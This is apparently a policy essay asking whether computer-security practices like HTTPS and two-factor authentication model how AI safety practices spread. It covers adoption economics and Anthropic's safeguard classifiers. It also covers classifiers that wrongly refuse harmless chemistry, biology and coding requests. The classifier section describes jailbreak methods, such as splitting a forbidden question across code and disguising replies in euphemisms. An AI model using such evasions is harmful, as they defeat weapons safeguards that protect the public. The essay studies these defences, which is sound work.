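# Where technology security diffusion fails as an analogy for frontier AI safety

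## The comparison and the conditions it depends on

Diffusion is the spread of a practice from the firms that adopt it first to the rest of an industry. Computer security has several well-known examples. Websites adopted encryption, which scrambles traffic so that eavesdroppers cannot read it. Software firms began to pay outsiders for reporting flaws, a practice known as bug bounties, and many now look for weaknesses while writing code rather than after release. Some people expect AI safety practices to spread the same way, from the most careful frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the current limit of capability) to their rivals. If they are right, governments can leave a good deal of AI safety to competition.

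AI researchers already borrow from security on the technical side. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) chose cybersecurity as their model over other high-stakes fields such as nuclear power. They borrowed its lists of the functions an organisation must perform, its safety activities for each stage of a system's life, and its catalogues of attackers' techniques. These methods help organise the work, but they don't determine whether a competitor will do it. Ee and colleagues addressed their recommendations to standards bodies, government agencies and the industry, and judged that the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made in July 2023 left significant room for further commitments or legislation.

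### The race to the top

The main proponents of the optimistic account of how safety practices spread are Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that the company's aim was to build carefully while succeeding commercially, "and to make safety something on which AI companies compete". He calls this a race to the top, in which one developer's safer practice puts pressure on rivals to copy it. He accepts that there is also commercial pressure on each developer to take less care, which produces a race to the bottom.

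Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave a fuller account that November. He says that other companies can adopt technical safety methods once a developer publishes them, that responsible practices attract talented staff and encourage rivals to match them, and that detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He gives most detail on recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate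 it because it works implicitly and through many separate decisions.

He says the phrase does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also admits a tension, because a company can do more to raise others' standards when it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. A company that is behind can still raise others' standards to some extent.

The recruiting story is plausible, since a company that keeps losing researchers to a competitor has good reason to listen when they explain why. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own account, which supports his strategy, and he names neither the practices nor the rivals. A rival may also take an interest in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, likes the mechanism and thinks its effects are usually good. He notes, however, that a candidate may cite a practice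 just to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead the rival to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. His larger objection is that Anthropic races on capability in order to race on safety, a tension Amodei admits, and so draws its rivals into both races. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because he finds even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

Steven Adler, who previously led dangerous capabilities testing for OpenAI, according to his Lawfare contributor profile, *Steven Adler*, raises a different kind of doubt. In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*, Adler (2025) grants that competition produces some safety improvements. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, the developer hurries to fix it, and once one company has found a fix, the others must find one too. But he denies that this pressure will get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough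 practices. His example is that Meta published a safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, 17 months after Anthropic did.

It matters that *every* developer adopts if overall safety depends on the least careful one. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science* by the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, illustrates this with a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall against a siege, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If two champions settle the matter in single combat, it depends on the best fighter, and in a war of attrition it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Adding more people makes the city safer when efforts add up, and less safe when safety depends on the weakest effort.

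Both patterns occur in AI. Research on safety methods adds up, because each laboratory can use the techniques that others publish. Preventing the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons is a weakest-link problem, because precautions by four developers don't stop a fifth from releasing one. A race to the top can greatly increase the total effort and the best effort without raising the minimum, which is the subject of Adler's complaint.

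Both sides accept that voluntary competition is not sufficient. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Adler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has not claimed otherwise. They disagree about how much competition can achieve, and for which practices.

### Five conditions for unaided spread

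A practice is likely to spread without help from law or organised pressure when it meets five conditions: it costs little, outsiders can see whether a firm has it and whether it works, users want it, it protects the firm that adopts it, and it puts that firm at little disadvantage to its competitors. A practice that does very well on one condition can sometimes spread despite doing badly on another.

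Much of the thinking behind the list comes from attempts to explain why computer security was so poor. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do, contrary to the common view that better technical tools would solve the problem. This history gives some reason to doubt that security is a good model of a practice that spreads by itself.

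The condition that a security measure protects its adopter can fail because of an externality, which *Information Security Economics* defines as a side-effect of an economic transaction that may help or harm third parties. Somebody who connects an insecure computer to the internet does not bear all the harm that results, just as somebody who burns coal does not bear all the harm from the smoke. Anderson cites an observation by the economist Hal Varian about attacks in which criminals take over thousands of private computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. Computer owners might happily spend $100 on software that protects their own machines, but they are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

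Who bears a harm can depend on law as much as on technology. When a customer in the United States disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost never possible. Anderson reports that banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to take more care. American banks spent less on security than European banks and still suffered much less fraud. Because the machines did the same job in both places, the comparison is fairly good evidence that a firm protects people better when it has to pay for failing to.

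Some protections give an early adopter almost no benefit because their value depends on how many others adopt them, so everyone may wait for someone else to go first. Anderson and Moore contrast two pairs of internet protocols. SSH, for logging in securely to distant machines, and IPsec, for securing traffic between networks, spread because a firm gained from using them internally even if no other firm did. DNSSEC was meant to secure the internet's address book and S-BGP its routing, but in 2006 it was still a challenge to get anyone to adopt them. The history of security therefore includes both the failures that sceptics predict for AI and the successes that optimists cite.

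The condition that outsiders can see the result is based on information asymmetry, which means that one side of a bargain knows more than the other. The classic treatment is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which is about used cars. In Anderson's version, a market holds 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000 and only lemons are sold.

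Akerlof also showed that trade can vanish even when every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose that the quality *x* of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* of 2 or less, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of *p*/2. To a buyer it is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Raising the price above 2 brings out no better cars, so nobody buys a car at any price.

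Software has the same problem. Vendors may claim that their products are secure, but buyers have no reason to believe them or pay more, so vendors have little reason to spend money on security. Anderson and Moore add that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is, which makes the problem worse than it is for used cars. The recruiting mechanism is vulnerable too. A candidate who turns down a job sees the rival's practices mostly from outside, so a rival that wants such candidates back has to look as if it does X, which may be easier than doing it.

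Inspection is a remedy only if the inspector answers to the people who rely on the results. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure systems, the government carried out the evaluations it relied on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory. Anderson argues that this gave vendors a motive to shop around for the most lenient laboratory, and he found the approach unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. His sample is small, and disputed cases are unlikely to be typical, but his point about the vendors' motive does not depend on them.

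User demand and competitive loss are hard to separate in the software of that period. Customers generally rewarded vendors for new features and for reaching the market first. A company building a platform, such as an operating system, also had to win over the programmers who wrote applications for it, and strict security made their work harder. The attitude Anderson summed up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was therefore rational. A vendor who delayed release to get security right risked losing the market permanently, because customers who had settled on another platform found it expensive to leave.

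A security measure can be worthwhile in principle but cost more than a sensible firm will pay. In a longer survey with the same title as their *Science* review, Anderson and Moore describe a model by Gordon and Loeb in which a firm that maximises its expected benefit might spend only a small fraction of its expected loss on security. Such a firm may prefer to protect moderately vulnerable assets and leave the most vulnerable alone, because those can be too expensive to defend.

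### The adoption rule

A single inequality brings the five conditions together. A firm that cares only about its own returns adopts a measure if

Δp × L + D > C + R

Here Δp is how much the measure lowers the probability of some harm, L is the loss the firm itself would suffer if that harm occurred, and D is the added revenue from buyers who notice the measure. On the other side, C is the direct cost, and R is what the firm loses to rivals because the measure slows it down or weakens its product. Visibility has no symbol of its own, but it affects both D and L. Buyers cannot pay extra for something they cannot detect, which keeps D low, and a firm may escape any loss from a harm that nobody traces back to it, which keeps L low.

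Two examples with invented figures show how much the total can differ. In the first, a web shop considers a security measure that its customers can see. In the second, an AI developer considers a safeguard that its customers do not notice and that would delay its next model.

| | Web shop | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of harm (Δp) | 10% | 1% |
| Firm's own loss (L) | $2m | $20bn |
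| Expected loss avoided (Δp × L) | $0.2m | $0.2bn |
| Added revenue (D) | $0.1m | none |
| **Total gain to the firm** | **$0.3m** | **$0.2bn** |
| Direct cost (C) | $0.05m | $0.1bn |
| Competitive loss (R) | none | $1bn |
| **Total cost to the firm** | **$0.05m** | **$1.1bn** |

The shop gains six times what it spends, and would adopt the measure even if no customer noticed. The developer would pay more than five times what it gains, so it declines. But if the harm would cost people outside the company $1 trillion, the safeguard spares them an expected 1% × $1tn = $10bn. That is about nine times the safeguard's full cost to the developer, but the developer counts none of it when deciding.

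The competitive loss, R, determines whether the developer adopts the safeguard. Without R, the safeguard would bring in $0.2bn and cost $0.1bn, so the developer would adopt it out of self-interest. Much of R is a transfer between companies, because the customers a delayed developer loses mostly go to its competitors. Society as a whole loses only what users lose from the delay. If all developers accepted the same delay at the same time, most of R would disappear.

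Amodei's argument amounts to a claim about D. As defined above, D counts only buyers, but it should also include recruits, because a researcher who would otherwise have joined a competitor is worth money to the company. In the example, the race to the top changes the outcome only if the customers and staff whom the safeguard attracts are worth more than $0.9bn to the company. That is conceivable for a famous practice at a large developer, but much harder to believe for a safeguard that few people outside the company could describe.

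The rule leaves out motives other than profit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial chunks of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. A company that behaves this way will adopt measures that fail the inequality, which helps explain why there is a first adopter. But diffusion depends on other companies, which may not share that mission. The rule also assumes that Δp is known. A shop can look at how often other shops are broken into, but a developer has only judgement to go on for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a developer that doubts the danger will put Δp close to zero.

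### The limit on a firm's own loss

A company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, however much damage it does. This caps L, so harm beyond the cap doesn't count in the rule. A web shop's losses seldom come near the cap, because most of the costs of a break-in are small compared with the value of the business. An AI developer's losses might reach it if the harms that its own executives warn about are possible.

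The $20bn in the example is low for the largest developers. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). If L is that figure instead of $20bn, the expected loss avoided is 1% × $1.75tn = $17.5bn, far above the $1.1bn cost, so the developer would adopt the safeguard. Any L above $110bn, about 6% of Anthropic's value that day, would lead to the same decision.

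Even the richest developers may have too little incentive to prevent accidents. The $17.5bn figure depends on the accident wiping out the company. A disaster that costs strangers $1 trillion might cost the developer much less than 6% of its value if nobody can prove which model was involved, if courts find that the company took reasonable care, or if customers have nowhere better to go. With cash machines, the British banks could certainly have afforded to refund their customers, but they grew careless because they seldom had to. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants existing liability law to stay in force but disagrees with those who think it is enough.

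R also grows with the company's value. Much of a $1.75 trillion valuation reflects what investors expect from the company's future models. A delay that lowered the valuation by 1% would cost the owners $17.5bn, as much as the entire gain just calculated under the most favourable assumption.

Even perfect liability would not make a company's owners bear all of a harm larger than the company's value. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and the courts took everything Anthropic had, its owners would bear 17.5% of the harm. The owners of a $20bn company that released an equally dangerous model would bear at most 0.2%, and by Adler's reasoning that company's decision matters as much as Anthropic's.

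## How protection became cheap in web encryption and in AI safeguard classifiers

The direct cost of a protective measure, C in the adoption rule, can fall substantially after the first firms adopt it. Owners of public websites no longer have to pay anyone to encrypt them, and the filters that stop AI models from helping people make weapons have become far cheaper to run. Web encryption probably fits the optimistic account of diffusion better than any other security practice, because nearly every page people load now has it, though its low price only partly explains why it spread.

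### What HTTPS and certificates do

A browser that fetches a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, sends its request and receives the reply as readable text. Anyone who controls a machine along the route, such as the owner of a café's wireless network, can read the page or alter it before it arrives. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, notes that the web began as a way for scientists to share information. Sending pages as readable text did little harm then, but people now use the web to shop and exchange private messages.

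HTTPS carries the same messages as HTTP, but over an encrypted connection. According to *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues, this prevents machines along the route from reading or changing the messages and lets the browser check that it has reached the intended site.

The last protection depends on a certificate, a digital document that ties a site's name to an encryption key. A certification authority issues the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the name, and the browser checks the certificate before trusting the connection. Without that check, an attacker could pose as a bank and set up a properly encrypted connection with the bank's customer.

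Even with HTTPS, an eavesdropper can often see which site somebody is visiting and roughly how much data passes. Encryption also does not protect against attacks that work through the page itself.

### How encryption spread

For most of the internet's history, websites generally did not use HTTPS. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* (Aertsen, 2016) attributes the delay to technical complexity and adverse economic incentives. A site owner had to get a certificate, usually for a fee, install it correctly and remember to renew it, while much of the benefit went to visitors.

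Over the next few years, reports of tampering and surveillance prompted many large sites to switch to HTTPS. Google began to count HTTPS in its search rankings, though only as "a very lightweight signal". Let's Encrypt, a new certificate authority, issued free certificates and automated the process of getting them. By January 2017, little more than a year after it started, it had over 20 million active certificates. The processing burden had also shrunk. Slashdot's *HTTPS Adoption Has Reached the Tipping Point* summarised the security researcher Troy Hunt's argument that encrypted sites were no longer as slow as they used to be.

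Browser makers also pressured sites to encrypt. In early 2017, Firefox and Chrome began warning people who were about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page, and Chrome eventually showed "Not Secure" in the address bar as well. Browser makers limited some new features, such as one that lets a site keep working offline, to encrypted sites.

Felt and colleagues measured this process partway through. Among 100 popular sites that Google did not own, the share sending visitors to HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. In a scan of roughly a million sites, the share offering HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40% in ten months, but only 10% used it by default at the end of that period (a later passage of the same paper gives 17%). Less popular sites were less likely to support HTTPS, with the share falling steadily from 87% of the top 100 to 51% of the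 top 100,000. Because people spend so much time on the largest sites, over half of desktop browsing already used HTTPS. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) also observed that most page views had protection because a minority of popular sites provided it.

Large and small sites seem to have switched to HTTPS for different reasons. Felt and colleagues attribute the growth among top sites to public demand and to browser features reserved for HTTPS. They attribute the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that switched on encryption for their customers. These are judgements, since the changes overlapped and the study had no comparison group. All but one of the researchers worked for Google or Mozilla, which had campaigned for HTTPS. But the explanation is reasonable, because a large shop would have paid for a certificate anyway, whereas the owner of a small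 blog had little to gain and would encrypt only if it took almost no money or effort.

Anyone can find out within seconds whether a site supports HTTPS, either in a browser or with a free testing tool such as Mozilla's, which connects to the site, requests its home page and checks the certificate. Such checks were already easy in April 2016, yet 70% of the sites on the long list offered no HTTPS at all, so site owners were not holding back because nobody could see what they were doing. Easy checking made it possible to reward or punish sites automatically, but someone still had to introduce the rewards or penalties.

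### The browser as gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a party that can penalise firms for lacking a practice. Browser makers were well placed to be gatekeepers because sites reach nearly all their visitors through a browser. They also had little to lose by warning users about sites without HTTPS, since Google's own sites already supported it and a warning didn't prevent anyone from opening a page.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the encrypted share of Chrome's page loads rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. It also announces a stronger penalty for public sites without HTTPS. From version 154, scheduled for October 2026, Chrome would by default warn users before opening any such site they had not visited recently.

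In a trial before the 2025 announcement, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of all page loads were unencrypted, warnings would have been far more frequent, and many users might have blamed the browser. The warnings could therefore become stricter only as more sites adopted encryption. With free certificates, sites that would not have paid for one began to encrypt. Their adoption made harsher warnings tolerable, and those warnings gave the remaining sites a reason to encrypt too.

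Some sites still had not switched to encryption. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic, and judged that for many of them switching was not unusually hard but "simply has not received attention". Even when a measure is free and well understood, some firms won't adopt it until somebody makes them.

### How a safeguard classifier works

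Safeguard classifiers are AI's nearest equivalent to web encryption, at least on cost. They are separate models that screen what goes into or comes out of an AI system and block dangerous content. Developers use them because users find jailbreaks, which are ways of wording dangerous requests that get around a model's training to refuse them. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Somebody without a scientific background would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon, and could use a universal jailbreak to get them all.

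*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry, and what to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training generated example questions and answers from the list. The team then translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise forbidden requests in unfamiliar forms.

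One classifier read the user's prompt, and another read the reply as the model produced it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated the probability that the finished reply would be harmful, and it cut the reply off if that probability passed a threshold.

An early version was hard to break but unusable. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it for cash prizes. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours, but nobody found a method that drew reasonably detailed answers to all ten test questions. The system achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

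A later version in the same paper was practical. It refused over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts that used techniques it wasn't trained on, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. The human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version, though people often quote those hours together with these figures.

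### Why the 2026 version costs so little

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two ways around the first design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and tell the model to put them together. Or the attacker could have the model disguise its reply, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the classifier reading the reply didn't flag it. To fix this, they used an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It let through fewer attacks but used 50% more compute than the system it replaced.

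The team then reduced the compute needed by using a lighter filter to decide which conversations needed a heavier one. In their first attempt, the lighter filter used a third as much compute as the heavier one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Average compute use was therefore 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 times that of running the heavier filter on everything. Many false alarms were acceptable because the lighter filter only passed conversations on and never refused them.

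Most of the remaining cost came from the cheap filter, so the team replaced it with a linear probe. As a language model works, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed a to write its reply, so the probe adds very little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

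In the final system, the probe runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. If the probe's own compute is negligible, the system uses on average 0.055 times the compute needed to run the external classifier on everything. This is roughly an eighth of the 0.43 above, which matches the eightfold reduction the team reports. The table gives their results for each design.

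| System | Computing cost, relative to previous generation | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious break here means an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to serve the traffic of Claude Opus 4, one of its large models. The percentage would be higher for a small model, because the same external classifier would be larger relative to the model.

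In the 2026 like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the previous generation to 0.05% for the new one. Anthropic reports a fall of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper.

The lower cost is not in much doubt, because it follows from the design, but the evidence for better protection is thinner. Attackers found one serious break in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, against 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If breaks are independent, a system no better than the old one would still show one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts working outside the prize programme did find some for the two-stage filter, after considerable effort.

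### Costs that the compute bill leaves out

The average refusal rate is a poor guide to how often the most affected users are refused. Sharma and colleagues noticed that false alarms were more common on chemistry questions, so the system might annoy a chemist even if most users never noticed it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, made this problem much more visible because its safeguards also covered biology and cybersecurity.

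When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model usually answers it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happened in under 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these diversions on biology questions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Evidently, most of the earlier diversions involved requests that Anthropic was content for Fable 5 to answer, such as interpreting lab results. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which many customers pay for.

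Diversions also make a product look worse to people choosing between models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. Its combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. This lowered its score only a little, and Fable 5 would have come slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even without the diversions. A company buying software for a biology laboratory has more reason to be concerned about diversions.

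A developer can reduce such annoyance by hiding a safeguard, but it loses customers' trust if they find out. Anthropic tried this with some of Fable 5's safeguards. In an apology quoted on Willison's blog (2026), the company explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic concluded that it had chosen wrongly and began to show users when a request went to the weaker model. Here the condition that outsiders can see a measure conflicts with the condition that it imposes little burden. HTTPS had no such conflict, because knowing that a connection is encrypted does not help anyone decrypt it.

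The most burdensome term may have been data retention. Some misuse becomes apparent only across many sessions and accounts, so a filter that checks each conversation separately and keeps no record will miss it. Anthropic therefore kept Fable 5 users' prompts and the model's replies for 30 days, overriding earlier agreements under which it had kept nothing. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally saw the security value of this, but many in regulated industries found the terms difficult to accept. A bank or law firm may have its own duties about who can hold its clients' information.

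In September 2026, Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement and announced a system that will let customers hold the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks send warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the data. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can have Anthropic retain nothing. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, described the change as a retreat after pushback from businesses and noted that it followed OpenAI's adoption of zero retention. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Competition spread a practice between the two companies, but that practice was a concession to customers.

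Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default for its newest models, including Fable 5.2, but customers obtained an exemption from retention because it interfered with their own obligations. The real-time classifiers, which most of these customers seldom notice, still apply to all traffic, even where Anthropic retains nothing.

It is hard to say how much business the retention rule cost Anthropic. The company's revenue still grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8bn. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, considers that growth weak by the company's standards and blames it partly on the retention problem, but also on unpopular models and a strong competitor.

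Such losses matter more now that computing costs have fallen. In an invented example, a developer spends $10bn a year running its models and earns $30bn from them. Classifiers that add 23.7% to running costs would cost it $2.37bn a year, while at 1% they would cost $0.1bn. If false alarms and awkward terms drive away customers worth 1% of revenue, the developer loses another $0.3bn, three times the lower computing cost. Reducing false alarms would then affect the decision to adopt classifiers much more than further savings on computing.

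### Rivals and open-weight models

OpenAI uses a comparable system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as having two tiers. A fast filter checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and a more expensive classifier examines those that do. Anthropic's first filter looks for attempted jailbreaks instead. OpenAI described its tiers in 2025, before Anthropic published its own, so the similarity does not show that OpenAI followed Anthropic. Both companies may have responded to the same danger and the same need to save money. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the broader industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

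A classifier offers little protection for an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run. The classifiers in both Anthropic papers work because customers can reach the model only through the company's computers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. The same is true of a linear probe, even though it reads the model's internal activations, because the user's own software would have to run the probe and act on its output.

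The only safeguard left in a downloaded model is its training to refuse, which may not be much of an obstacle. Sharma and colleagues tested a random sample of the prompts that people had used to attack their first system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Safety training reduced this only to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The sample may understate how well training works against blunt requests, because the attackers had often softened their wording to get past the classifiers, but a determined attacker would also do that.

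Making classifiers cheaper cannot solve this problem. A visitor to a shop's website wants the connection encrypted, but the person a weapons classifier is meant to stop would disable it however little it cost. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers could run a classifier on their traffic, but anyone with the hardware could still run the model privately without one. Protection against weapons is therefore still a weakest-link problem, because it depends on the most capable model that someone can run without a classifier.

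### Who could be AI's gatekeeper

Cloud platforms are the closest counterpart to browsers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and they could refuse to carry any model that lacks a tested classifier. They could also apply their own classifiers to the open-weight models they host. But a platform that turns away a popular model loses sales to another platform, whereas a browser loses very little by warning about a site. A platform that tested its rivals' safeguards could also use the test to favour its own models. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud providers it depends on compete with it through their own models and might favour those in price or placement.

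At present, developers put pressure on platforms. Anthropic's terms for its most capable models apply on every platform that offers them. But the company acknowledges in its prospectus that customer identity checks vary with how customers get access, so a platform may be less strict than Anthropic.

Large buyers have already shown that they can change a developer's behaviour. More than 100 businesses helped shape Anthropic's revised retention terms, including members of a group representing the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Eight of its members worked with Anthropic on questions such as who holds the data and the encryption keys. They used their influence mainly to protect their own information. They also wanted monitoring that could catch stolen passwords and misbehaving software agents, because those threaten the bank. They had less reason to insist on a filter against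 biological weapons, which would protect everyone else. Sending the warnings to the customer also works well if a thief is using the customer's account, but less well if the customer is misusing the model.

An insurer might demand stronger protection if it had to pay for the damage. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An insurer covering such claims could charge developers with good classifiers less, or refuse to cover developers without them. But there is no record of past losses from AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate that discount from. The insurer would also care little about harm above its policy limit or harm that nobody could trace to the model.

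Governments have the most power. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That is a stronger effect than any browser warning has had on a website. The department can also test safeguards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But restrictions on two models from one company give other developers no standard to meet that is comparable to Chrome's. Chrome applies the same test to every public site, and any owner can avoid the warning by installing a free certificate.

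## What users asked for in two-factor authentication and in GPT-4o

Visitors to a website get encryption without doing anything, so the spread of HTTPS shows little about how much they wanted it. Two-factor authentication is a better test of demand, because for years users had to turn it on themselves and then accept an extra step when logging in. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so it keeps out a thief who has only the password.

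### When protection was optional

Very few Twitter (now X) users turned on two-factor authentication. WeLiveSecurity (2021), citing the company's figures, reported that 2.3% of active accounts had some form of it in the second half of 2020. A year later the share was 2.6%, according to X's *Account Security*. The option was free and protected the person who chose it, so neither price nor an externality explains the low uptake. But many Twitter accounts are hardly worth stealing, and their owners may have taken more care with a bank account.

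Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had already argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people reject security advice rationally, because following it takes more effort than it saves. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it stops the attack completely.

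Herley's general condition is that advice does more good than harm only if

Δp × H > ΔCost

where H is the harm to a victim, Δp is how much the advice lowers the chance of becoming one, and ΔCost is the extra effort. This is the adoption rule with a user in place of the firm.

Much real advice failed this test badly. Herley estimated that phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to trick people out of their passwords, cost Americans $60m a year. That came to 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online, less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If each of them spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the effort would cost $15.9bn a year, about 265 times the losses.

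Users did not bear most of those losses. American rules limited a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and some large financial firms promised to refund all such losses. Making banks liable encourages them to be careful, but it also gives customers less reason to protect their accounts. That may be worthwhile, since a bank can secure millions of accounts with one decision.

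Herley did not examine two-factor authentication, but his method can easily be applied to it. In a hypothetical example, a user spends 20 seconds on a code once a week, or about 17 minutes a year. If losing the account would take up 10 hours, the codes save time only if they lower the yearly chance of losing it by more than 2.9 percentage points. Herley put the share of people who fell for phishing at 0.37% a year. An average can mislead, however, because some people have much more to lose than 10 hours, such as a journalist with confidential sources or somebody whose email account gives access to all their others.

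Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people make this calculation. They invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account that held up to $5 of real money. They told each participant the chance of the account being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much two-factor authentication would reduce that risk (50% or 90%). Each time the researchers drew a number to decide who was hacked, the best protection against the highest risk cut the chance of losing $5 from 50% to 5%, which was worth $2.25. The weakest protection against the lowest risk was worth 2.5 cents, hardly enough to justify typing in codes.

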